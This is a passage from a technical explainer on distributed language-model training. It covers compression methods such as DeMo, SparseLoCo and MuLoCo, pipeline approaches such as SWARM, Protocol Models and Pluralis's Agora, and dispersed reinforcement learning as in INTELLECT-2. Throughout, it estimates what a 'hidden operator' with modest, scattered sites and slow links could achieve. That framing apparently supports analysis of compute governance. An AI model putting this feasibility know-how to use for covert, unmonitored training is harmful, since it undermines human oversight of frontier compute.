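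### How well DeMo works

For the main test, Peng and colleagues trained a model with 1.18 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100s.

| Components sent per block of 4,096 | Data sent per chip and step | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 2,417 MB | 2.73 |
| 32 | 110 MB | 2.63 |
| 8 | 28 MB | 2.64 |
| 2 | 6.9 MB | 2.71 |
| 1 | 3.4 MB | 2.76 |

With two components per block, DeMo sent 350 times less data than ordinary training with AdamW and still ended with a slightly lower loss. But AdamW was run with its default settings. In a later version of the paper, the researchers tuned AdamW carefully on a 300-million-parameter model, and DeMo then did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. So DeMo's original advantage was probably due to a weak baseline.

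Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) also found a clear gap in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, with eight replicas. DeMo reached a loss of 2.83, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo with exchanges every 15 steps. Several of these researchers work at Covenant AI, which develops a competing method, so this isn't a neutral test. Nous found that DeMo beat DiLoCo when both compressed the data equally. The two findings are compatible because DiLoCo sent more than three times as much data as DeMo in the test by Sarfi and colleagues.

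Both groups also found evidence that DeMo does not depend on similarities between neighbouring entries. When Peng and colleagues replaced the cosine transform with a random rotation, which has no connection to neighbouring entries, DeMo worked about as well. Leaving out the transform made it worse. Sarfi and colleagues got a loss of 2.87 without the transform and 2.83 with it when they picked the largest entries separately in each block. When they picked them from whole matrices instead, leaving out the transform raised the loss from 2.84 to 3.48. The transform seems to help mainly by spreading each update over many parameters.

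DeMo scales poorly with the number of sites. Each replica selects different components, so the replicas can't simply add them up as they pass around a ring. Instead, each replica has to download every other replica's selection. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo for a small number of data centres. Inside each centre, the chips can use ordinary data parallelism and act as one large replica. A few modest sites would probably use it the same way.

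### SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo sparsifies and quantizes DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients. Sending only the largest entries of each pseudo-gradient doesn't work well with the original DiLoCo. The researchers think this is because the outer optimizer's momentum repeats the large entries every round until they outweigh all the others.

Their solution was to remove the outer momentum and let error feedback take its place. After H inner steps, each replica does the following with its pseudo-gradient Δ and its store e:

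e ← 0.95 × e + Δ

sent = the largest entries of e, rounded to 2 bits

e ← e − sent

The replicas average what they have received, multiply the average by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared parameters. Each replica's store adds up the pseudo-gradients of earlier rounds, as momentum does, but drops each entry once the replica has sent it.

Sarfi and colleagues tested whether such a store can replace momentum. They first ran DiLoCo without outer momentum, and the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. The loss returned to 2.76 when they gave each replica its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round.

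The table shows the main comparison for the 512-million-parameter model. The total is the data in one exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Share of entries sent | Bits per value | One exchange | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 100% | 16 | 1,020 MB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 15 | 100% | 8 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
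| DeMo | 1 | 0.78% | 8 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 3.12% | 2 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 0.78% | 2 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 890 times less data. Choosing the largest entries was essential, since choosing a random 3.12% gave a loss of 2.98. Rounding values to 2 bits did not measurably worsen results compared with full 32-bit values, but training failed with 1 bit.

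In a test of a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and exchanges every 50 steps, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37. This was the largest model the researchers trained with all three methods. Covenant AI has since used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model, but did not run ordinary training at that size for comparison.

The positions of the entries sent take up more of each message than their values do. Sarfi and colleagues packed each position into 6.6 bits, close to the theoretical minimum of 6.3, and reported that this added negligible time. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found that such packing slowed their larger run too much, so they used the plain 12 bits per position. They sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, at 14 bits each for position and value together. Sending every entry in 32 bits would take 146 times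 as much data.

### MuLoCo

*MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the inner optimizer, replacing AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each update to a weight matrix as a whole. Such an update is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and Muon rescales it so that all directions have roughly equal strength. According to a summary of the paper, this makes the updates of different replicas more alike in shape, which should make them easier to average.

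MuLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo at every model size that Thérien and colleagues tested. It also worked with quantization and long gaps between exchanges. At 15 billion parameters, 16 replicas did nearly as well as one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise found that MuLoCo's loss was more than 2% lower than DiLoCo's with eight replicas. But evening out the outer update with AdamW lowered the loss about as much, and combining this with MuLoCo added little.

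Part of MuLoCo's advantage comes from Muon itself, which often trains better than AdamW at a single site too. In the later DeMo experiments, Muon beat AdamW under ordinary data parallelism. An operator with a single data centre could switch to Muon too, so the efficiency penalty of a dispersed Muon run should be measured against a single-site Muon run. Thérien and colleagues made that comparison and found that, with more than two replicas, MuLoCo stayed closer to its single-site baseline than DiLoCo did to its own.

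### Why savings multiply and losses add up

The average amount of data a replica sends per training step is

parameters × share of entries sent × bits per entry ÷ H

where the bits per entry include its position. Each saving changes a different factor, so the savings multiply, as they did in Streaming DiLoCo's 400-fold reduction.

The quality losses follow no such simple rule. Rare exchanges let the replicas drift apart, while sparsification delays some of the information that would bring them back together. Sarfi and colleagues measured this interaction in the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Ordinary training had a loss of 2.69. Sending only 0.78% of entries every 15 steps raised the loss by 0.10, and sending 25% every 100 steps raised it by 0.13. Sending 0.78% every 100 steps raised it by 0.40, much more than the other two increases combined.

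A likely reason is that 100 steps of training change more parameters substantially than 15 steps do, so a small selection misses more of the change. The best share of entries to send rose with H, from about 3% at 15 steps to 25% at 100. The replicas then sent an average of 0.21% of entries per training step at 15 steps and 0.25% at 100, so waiting longer did not reduce the share sent per step. The loss was also higher at 100 steps, at 2.82 instead of 2.70.

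Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit values and sending only 25% of entries would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, which used 8-bit values, over the same connections. This estimate multiplies a factor of two by a factor of four but leaves out the positions of the sent entries, which must also be transmitted. Even with ideal packing, each position adds about 3.2 bits to a 4-bit value when a replica sends a quarter of the entries, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 4.4. Epoch also warns that researchers haven't tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

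For the two towns with the 10-billion-parameter model, sending 4-bit values cuts a full exchange from 27 minutes to less than 7. The table compares the options on their 100-megabit-per-second link, assuming the chips wait during every exchange. The DeMo and SparseLoCo rows use the shares of entries and the packing from Sarfi and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | One exchange | Sending time, whole run | Share of time computing |
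|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 16-bit | 125 | 20 GB | 15 days | 51% |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit | 125 | 5 GB | 3.7 days | 80% |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit | 500 | 5 GB | 22 hours | 94% |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 1 | 195 MB | 18 days | 46% |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 15 | 336 MB | 2.1 days | 88% |

SparseLoCo would let the towns synchronize about every three minutes and still keep their chips busy most of the time. Adding Streaming DiLoCo could hide much of the remaining wait. Sarfi and colleagues combined the two methods on a 1-billion-parameter model and found no loss of quality.

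The advantage shrinks if the same 100 chips are spread over eight towns. Each town would have to download seven selections instead of one. This would take about as long as the 15 steps of computing between exchanges, so the chips would compute only about half the time. A central server could reduce the downloads somewhat by merging the selections before passing them on, but it would have to send both entries where two towns had picked different ones.

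## Training a model too large for any one site

DiLoCo and related methods reduce how often sites exchange data and how much they send, but every site must still hold a full copy of the model. The site with the least memory therefore limits the model's size. An operator can accept that limit and train a small model on more text, or split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers.

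### The memory limit

Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter (4 bytes) and AdamW's two running averages (8 bytes). A model with 10 billion parameters therefore fills two 80 GB chips. One with 70 billion needs 1.1 terabytes, or 14 chips, and one with 600 billion needs 9.6 terabytes, or 120 chips. These are minimums, because the chips also need room for intermediate results.

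A volunteer with a gaming card that has 24 GB of memory could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, while a server with eight H100s could train one with 40 billion.

### Training a small model on too much text

An operator with many small sites might have far more computing power than a small model can use well. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and text. The result is known as the Chinchilla optimum, after the model they trained to test it. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, put it at about 20 tokens per parameter for models like Llama. With N parameters, the standard rule then becomes

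training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

The best use of 100 times as much compute is to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. If the operator can't enlarge the model, all the extra compute has to go toward training on more text, and each additional trillion tokens helps less than the one before.

An operator with 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP could train a 70-billion-parameter model on the optimal 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same compute, a 10-billion-parameter model would process 9.8 trillion tokens, or 980 per parameter, and would probably still perform worse. If the operator had enough compute to train a 600-billion-parameter model optimally, the 10-billion-parameter model would need 720 trillion tokens to use it all, 48 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B.

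Some overtraining is normal. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, and developers often choose to overtrain because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The waste becomes serious only when the model is much too small for the available compute.

Most operators with data-centre chips would run short of computing power before memory. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter and H100s running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

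| Parameters | Memory for one replica | 80 GB chips needed to hold it | H100s needed to train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 160 GB | 2 | 4 |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 14 | 170 |
| 600 billion | 9.6 TB | 120 | 12,500 |

If 20 sites split the 12,500 chips evenly, each site would have about five times the memory it needed for a replica. Memory would become the tighter limit only with more than about a hundred sites.

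### Sending activations between sites

Pipeline parallelism avoids the limit by giving each site a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first site runs text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site, which runs them through its own layers, and so on. In the backward pass, the sites send gradients of the activations in the opposite direction. Each site needs memory only for its own layers, so, as Epoch AI points out, machines with little memory can take part without limiting the size of the model.

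The drawback is that sites have to communicate at every step. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens are 67 MB and take about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer were on a different machine, one forward pass would take about 3 minutes.

The two towns could split their 10-billion-parameter model in half. If the model represents each token with 5,120 numbers of 16 bits, the first town would have to send 41 GB of activations for a batch of 4 million tokens. That would take 55 minutes, twice as long as sending a gradient, and the second town would have to send just as much back. DiLoCo doesn't help here, because neither town can take hundreds of steps alone with half a model.

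### SWARM and the square-cube law

Wider models make this problem less severe. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a simplified pipeline in which each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result to the next. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers, so doubling n requires eight times as much computing but only four times as much data transfer. The paper calls this the square-cube law.

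In a language model, most of the computing per token grows with the square of the model's width (the number of values that represent each token), while the data sent per token grows only in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore halves the bandwidth needed for a given amount of computing. Ordinary data parallelism lacks this advantage because the gradient grows as fast as the computing.

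The SWARM training system applies this idea to slow, mismatched machines that are likely to drop out. Several machines hold copies of each stage. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, send each piece of the batch through one machine per stage, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine fails, the trainer sends its work to another in the same stage. When a stage loses too many machines, some machines from less busy stages download the parameters of the stage they join. The machines in each stage average their gradients before every update.

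Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a model with 1 billion parameters on inexpensive T4 GPUs connected at less than 200 megabits per second. They compressed the data to 8 bits and shared parameters across several layers, which also reduced the gradients they had to exchange. Without this sharing, the model would have had about 13 billion parameters.

### Protocol Models

Compressing activations much further is hard because an error in one layer affects every layer after it. When Ramasinghe and colleagues tried to compress activations 100-fold by keeping only the largest entries, training failed.

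Their own method, which they call both Subspace Networks and Protocol Models, changes the model so that there is less to send. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. Ramasinghe and colleagues allow the layers to add only combinations of a few shared patterns, for example 40 patterns in a model with a width of 4,096. These combinations form what mathematicians call a subspace. At each boundary between stages:

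1. The sender subtracts the parts that the receiver can look up for itself, namely a fixed list of numbers for the token and another for its position in the text.
2. It describes the remainder by how much of each pattern it contains, and sends those 40 amounts.
3. The receiver rebuilds the remainder from the patterns and adds the fixed parts back.

Suppose a token has three numbers instead of 4,096, the layers can add only multiples of the pattern (1, 2, 2), and the fixed part is (5, 0, 1). If the current values are (7, 4, 5), subtracting the fixed part leaves (2, 4, 4), which is twice the pattern, so the sender needs to send only the number 2. The system applies the same kind of compression to gradients in the backward pass. About every 500 steps, it adjusts the patterns slightly and sends the new ones to every stage.

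Ramasinghe and colleagues call this compression lossless because the receiver recovers exactly what the sender had. But restricting the layers could make the model worse at learning. They argue that the restriction does little harm, since the relevant parts of ordinary models drift towards a small number of patterns during training anyway. In a test with a 640-million-parameter model and 12 billion tokens, the restricted model reached a perplexity of 12.53 on web text, compared with 12.61 for an ordinary model. It processed 22,000 tokens per second over slow links, nearly as many as the ordinary model in a cluster. Without compression, the slow links allowed only 871 tokens per second.

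The largest test used a Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters on 64 L4 GPUs, which are fairly slow data-centre chips. The GPUs were in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training ran as fast as it did with the same GPUs in one region, and 13 times faster than without compression.

For the two towns, 100-fold compression reduces the activations to 410 MB per step, which take 33 seconds to send. The computing takes 13 seconds, so even if the link carried full traffic in both directions at once, the chips would be busy only about 40% of the time. The link would need about 250 megabits per second each way to keep up with the chips. With DiLoCo and H = 500, the chips would be busy 80% of the time on the existing link. Splitting the model makes sense for the towns only if neither town can hold the whole model.

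### Pluralis's public runs

In September 2025, Pluralis trained Node0, a 7.5-billion-parameter model, on volunteers' GPUs. Snewin reports 303 active participants, many with connections below 100 megabits per second. The run lasted more than three weeks and covered 36 billion tokens, or about five per parameter. Its loss followed that of a comparison run at a single site, but gradient averaging often failed, and some machines averaged with only 10% of their peers.

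*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer run, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. In total, 330 contributor machines helped train the model, about 60 at a time. Just over half had consumer cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), and the rest had professional ones such as the L40S. Pluralis split the model into seven stages. Machines holding the same stage trained separately and, every 20 steps, averaged 5% of their parameters in the background. They averaged each parameter about once every 400 steps, which is close to DiLoCo's interval.

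For each unit of peak computing speed, the system processed 63% as much text as a standard H100 cluster training Llama 3.1 8B, even though contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. At one point many left together, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

The 63% figure doesn't include any drop in model quality. The comparison run for quality had a slightly lower loss, but it lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and used the same restricted model and partial averaging. It therefore measures the effect of unreliable, mismatched machines. The effect of the restriction itself at this size remains unclear.

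The run also relied heavily on Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages on its own machines, supplied four machines for each middle stage and did all the averaging. Contributors needed at least 200 megabits per second and latency of at most 80 milliseconds. The reliance on Pluralis's machines would matter less to a hidden operator, who would own all the machines anyway. The small scale matters more, since the whole pool had a peak speed equal to only about 40 H100s.

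According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a 13-billion-parameter run followed in September 2026. It covered 62.4 billion tokens and tested a new design in which machines send activations directly to each other instead of through trainers. Even this model would fit on three 80 GB chips. Pluralis splits its models because volunteers' cards are small, so its runs don't show that the method works for a model too large for a modest site. DiLoCoX-107B was a much larger test that combined pipeline stages with exchanges like DiLoCo's.

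### Splitting experts between sites

Mixture-of-experts models reach the memory limit much sooner than ordinary ones. Their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The compute depends on the parameters each token uses, but the memory depends on all of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the same arithmetic as in the table, about 950 H100s could train it in 100 days, but one replica would fill 134 of them. If the 950 chips were spread over 20 sites, they would provide enough computing power, but no site could hold the model.

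Data centres often place different experts on different chips, but the chips then have to exchange tokens at every layer that contains experts. Avraham and colleagues left that approach out of Agora and used only pipeline and data parallelism, which they consider workable over the internet. Ryabinin and colleagues say that a 2020 method for spreading experts over volunteers' machines needed network speeds of at least 1 gigabit per second.

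A newer method called SPES avoids the constant exchange by having each site train only some of the experts and share the updated versions periodically (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*). A site then needs no gradients or optimizer state for the other experts. Early in training, SPES also mixes knowledge between experts so that they all learn the basics quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs with 48 GB each, connected over the internet, and report that it performed about as well as models trained in one place with similar compute. They report similar results for a 7-billion-parameter model and for a 9-billion-parameter one that started from an existing model, though all three are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

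Another approach gives each block of layers its own training goal, so the block can learn without activations from other sites. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, came close to matching ordinary training this way, but only with a small model on a small collection of text.

### Latency and unreliable links

With DiLoCo, latency delays a site once every few hundred steps, whereas in a pipeline it delays every piece of text at every boundary between stages, in both directions. In Agora's seven-stage pipeline, each text made 14 round trips between a trainer and the machines. At the maximum latency of 80 milliseconds, that adds 1.1 seconds per text.

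Agora kept its GPUs busy by processing many texts at once. About 745 trainers each handled one text at a time, and at the run's speed, a text took about 18 seconds to go through the model and back. Even so, the middle stages, where contributors worked, used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, compared with 36–39% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone. Part of the difference is that Pluralis gave the middle stages spare capacity. But Avraham and colleagues also found that latency and the type of GPU limited the run's speed, while bandwidth above the required minimum made little difference. Faster chips would make delays from latency and limited bandwidth harder to hide, because they would leave less computing time in which to send data.

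A pipeline is also more vulnerable to failures. Suppose eight sites each hold one-eighth of the model, and each is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. The pipeline would run only 92% of the time, whereas a DiLoCo run that continues without missing sites would lose about 1% of its computing power. Copying each stage to several sites solves most of this problem, and Pluralis argues that training would then slow down instead of stopping when machines go offline. But if the same eight sites hold two copies of each stage, each site needs twice as much memory.

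Avraham and colleagues reply that these difficulties shrink as models grow. Wider models and deeper stages do more computing for each number they send, and each stage takes longer to compute while latency stays the same. Compression may also improve, since their 8.6-billion-parameter model was 2.5 times as wide as an earlier 1-billion-parameter one but needed only 1.3 times as many patterns.

Suppose an operator trains a 600-billion-parameter model with a width of 20,000 on 12,500 H100s, using the same 100-fold compression as the two towns. Neighbouring stages would need about 4.4 gigabits per second in each direction, which is within the range Google used for its four-region DiLoCo run. The operator would have about 270 times the towns' computing speed but need only 18 times their bandwidth.

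Avraham and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this argument. Chips with limited memory can hold only so many layers, so larger models need more stages, and each stage adds round trips. They also say that two models are too few to establish how compression scales. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Pluralis researchers call this kind of training "now well established". That is fair for models of around 8 billion parameters, but Pluralis has not yet demonstrated such training for the much larger models that an operator would have to split.

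## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning across sites

Most of the methods described so far were developed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model's skills. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

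Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller amount of text, so splitting it across sites still requires DiLoCo or something similar. Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out because most of the chip time goes into generating attempts, which machines can do independently. Sites only need to exchange finished attempts and, occasionally, new parameters.

### Why generation takes most of the chip time

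Generating a token takes two floating-point operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. But a model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for each new token. According to Epoch AI, memory speed therefore limits generation, which takes more chip hours than the training that follows. The trainer also discards many attempts, because comparing attempts at a task provides no training signal if the model always solves it or never does.

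Generation used 80–84% of the chips in two large 2026 runs cited in *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026). In one of these runs, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, generation used 4,096 of 4,864 chips.

Generation also needs much less memory than training, because the machines store no gradients or optimizer state. At 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, a 600-billion-parameter model needs 15 chips instead of 120, at 80 GB per chip, plus some memory for the text in progress. Machines with too little memory for the whole model can split its layers between them. Prime Intellect did this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data on dispersed machines, and later used the data for INTELLECT-3's coding tasks.

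### One asynchronous cycle

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the generating machines stop after each batch and wait for new parameters. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them carry on with an older version. One cycle works as follows:

1. The trainer, a group of chips at one site, publishes version n of the parameters.
2. The generating sites download it in the background while they keep working with an earlier version, and then switch.
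3. Each machine takes a task and generates a group of attempts at it, often 16.
4. A program scores each attempt, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running code against tests.
5. The site sends the finished attempts to the trainer.
6. The trainer discards attempts from versions that are too old and groups in which every attempt got the same score. It uses the rest to compute version n + 1.

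Many systems use a method called GRPO for the last stage. It compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The trainer makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

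Sending the parameters takes far more traffic than sending the attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispersed run by Prime Intellect with a 32-billion-parameter model. Each new version of the parameters was 62 GB. The 4,096 attempts used in a step would total only about 160 MB, even at 10,000 tokens each and 4 bytes per token.

### How old the generating copy may be

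An older version of the model generates some text that the current model would not. Training on that text moves the model toward the older version as well as toward success. If the lag is long enough, this can ruin a training run.

Epoch AI gives 2 to 5 steps as the usual lag. Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as without any lag. But Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuroraRL* that a lag of several steps compromises quality, and they limit their own system to one step. The test on the small model doesn't settle this, since its texts were at most 2,048 tokens long and bigger models are harder to keep stable.

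Fanucci and El Hassani measured the effect directly on a 9-billion-parameter model. They compared the uncorrected update with one that removes the pull toward the older version, using a similarity score that is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score was 0.98 at a lag of two steps, 0.75 at four and 0.61 at eight. But in a second run, the pull at a lag of eight was a sixth as strong. They conclude that the damage depends on how the model has been changing, so no fixed number of steps is safe for every run.

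Early results can also mislead. In another of their tests, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on attempts from a copy that was four steps old and had noise added to its parameters. Training without correction did better at first but collapsed after about 40 steps at a higher learning rate and 184 at a lower one, while training with correction stayed stable.

The usual correction ignores or gives less weight to tokens that the old and new versions of the model would choose with very different probabilities. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) ignored tokens whose probability had fallen by more than half or risen more than fivefold. They also dropped any attempt written by more than eight successive versions. The choice of algorithm mattered at that lag, because one they tried collapsed.

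The size of a "step" varies between training runs. Each step of INTELLECT-2 contained eight optimizer updates, so its two-step lag meant about 16 updates. Some kinds of post-training tolerate little lag. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) mentions one example, a form of distillation in which one model learns from a second model's evaluation of output the first has just produced.

### Sending only the parameters that changed

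Delivering new parameters faster reduces the lag. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1–3% of parameters change in a typical reinforcement-learning step, so the trainer can send just those.

Because of rounding, most parameters in the generating machines' copies stay the same after a reinforcement learning step. The trainer stores parameters as 32-bit numbers, but the copies use 16-bit numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Reinforcement learning typically moves a parameter by about 0.000001 per step, a hundred times less than pretraining does. A parameter near 0.02 would need about 120 such moves in the same direction to reach the next 16-bit value, so fewer than 1% of parameters of this size change in the copy in any one step.

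Ruan and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each transfer shrank by a factor of 79. Overall, training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar savings of up to about 100-fold, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports more than 100-fold over the public internet. Unlike the compression in DisTrO or SparseLoCo, these methods lose no information, because the receiver ends up with exactly the parameters a full transfer would have delivered.

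The two towns could post-train their 10-billion-parameter model this way. One town would train on about 20 of its chips, and the remaining 80 chips across the two towns would generate attempts. Sending all the parameters at 100 megabits per second would take 27 minutes, longer than a whole training step in INTELLECT-2. Reducing the data 79-fold would cut this to 20 seconds, and sending back a full batch of attempts would take less than 15 seconds, so the household connection that made pretraining difficult would be nearly idle.

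### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was the first large public test of the idea. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it over two weeks on 285,000 maths and coding tasks. Answers scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus a penalty for missing a requested length. Prime Intellect's own cluster did the training, while outside contributors generated the model's attempts at the tasks. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

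The trainer sent each new version to a set of relay servers in pieces, so that contributors could start downloading before the whole file had reached the relays. Each machine favoured relays that had been fast and reliable, and checked the assembled file against a reference code. Reaching every machine took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the run with shorter answers, it took another 22 minutes for enough checked attempts to arrive for a batch, the same time the trainer needed for a step. In the main run, where answers ran up to about 10,000 tokens, collecting a batch took 29 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report little idle time, because the contributors continued generating during each transfer.

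Because anyone could join, Prime Intellect had to check that contributors had run the right model. Every 32 tokens, the software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted machine could then process a finished text in one pass, up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compare fingerprints. The system also assigned tasks by a fixed rule, so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones, and rejected attempts that ended suspiciously early. It expelled contributors whose work failed the checks.

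Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, so about four-fifths of the work ran on machines that never communicated with each other.

The resulting model was hardly better than the one Prime Intellect had started with:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
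| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

An AIME exam set has 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points amounts to less than one question. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmarking in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They say this might be due to the dispersed training or to flaws common to reinforcement learning at the time.

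Jaghouar and colleagues attribute INTELLECT-2's small improvement to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and had little left to gain. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same training in one cluster for comparison. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works over the internet, but it leaves much uncertainty about the quality of the models the system can produce.

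### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took two months, including preliminary experiments.

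Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they left the dispersed approach. The simplest explanation is that a developer who can rent enough chips in one place prefers to train there, even if it already has working software for training across many sites. A single cluster suited the supervised stages, the first of which alone covered about 217 billion tokens, and made it easier to run the thousands of isolated test environments that executed the model's code.

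But little of the reinforcement learning had to happen in one building. Of its 60 machines, 44 generated attempts, each as a server with no link to the others. A step took about 25 minutes, long enough for a connection of 1.1 gigabits per second to deliver a full 16-bit copy of the model to another site. Sending only the changes might cut the required speed to tens of megabits per second. The lower figure is a rough estimate, because INTELLECT-3 used the Muon optimizer and Ruan and colleagues' explanation for the small number of changes rests on runs with other settings.

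### Dispersed runs in 2026

The clearest success so far is Fanucci and El Hassani's run in October and November 2026 on Reliquary, a network that pays outsiders for computing. Over 11 days, 161 accounts generated attempts for a 9-billion-parameter model, on hardware ranging from gaming cards to the newest data-centre chips. One machine with eight GPUs did all the training, on 15.75 billion tokens. It accepted attempts from model versions up to 16 behind the current one, though the average lag was 2.3 versions.

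To handle outdated model versions and untrusted contributors, the network supplied the random numbers that each machine used to choose its tokens. The trainer could then repeat each choice with the same random numbers and its own newer parameters. For the 1.2% of tokens where the results differed, it trained on its own choice instead. Too many differences meant that a contributor had used the wrong model, so the system rejected the work. A hidden operator could trust the probabilities its own machines reported, so the ordinary corrections for outdated versions would be enough.

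The model improved on all eight benchmarks. It went from 17% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), from 41% to 62% on LiveCodeBench, and from 73% to 91% on AIME 2025. These gains are far larger than INTELLECT-2's, but the starting model had only had supervised fine-tuning, so it had much more room to improve. Two of the largest improvements were on tasks similar to those in training. Fanucci and El Hassani ran the evaluation themselves and, like Prime Intellect, did no comparison run at a single site.

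The trainer was the bottleneck. It spent 87% of its time computing updates and 10% waiting for attempts, so more contributors would hardly have sped up the run.

Companies have begun to distribute reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. According to Ruan and colleagues, the software company Cursor trained Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions because no single region could hold the whole system. Cursor could rent from professional cloud providers, so its setup is closer to Google's multi-region training than to small sites on home internet connections.

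### Starting from an open-weight model

INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 each began with a model that another company had pretrained and released for free. A hidden operator could do the same and wouldn't need to pretrain across sites.

Starting from a downloaded model would save a lot of compute. Pretraining Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. INTELLECT-3's 512 chips would have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they had all run at peak speed for the full two months, and the real figure must be well below that. A downloaded model usually includes its maker's post-training too, as QwQ-32B did.

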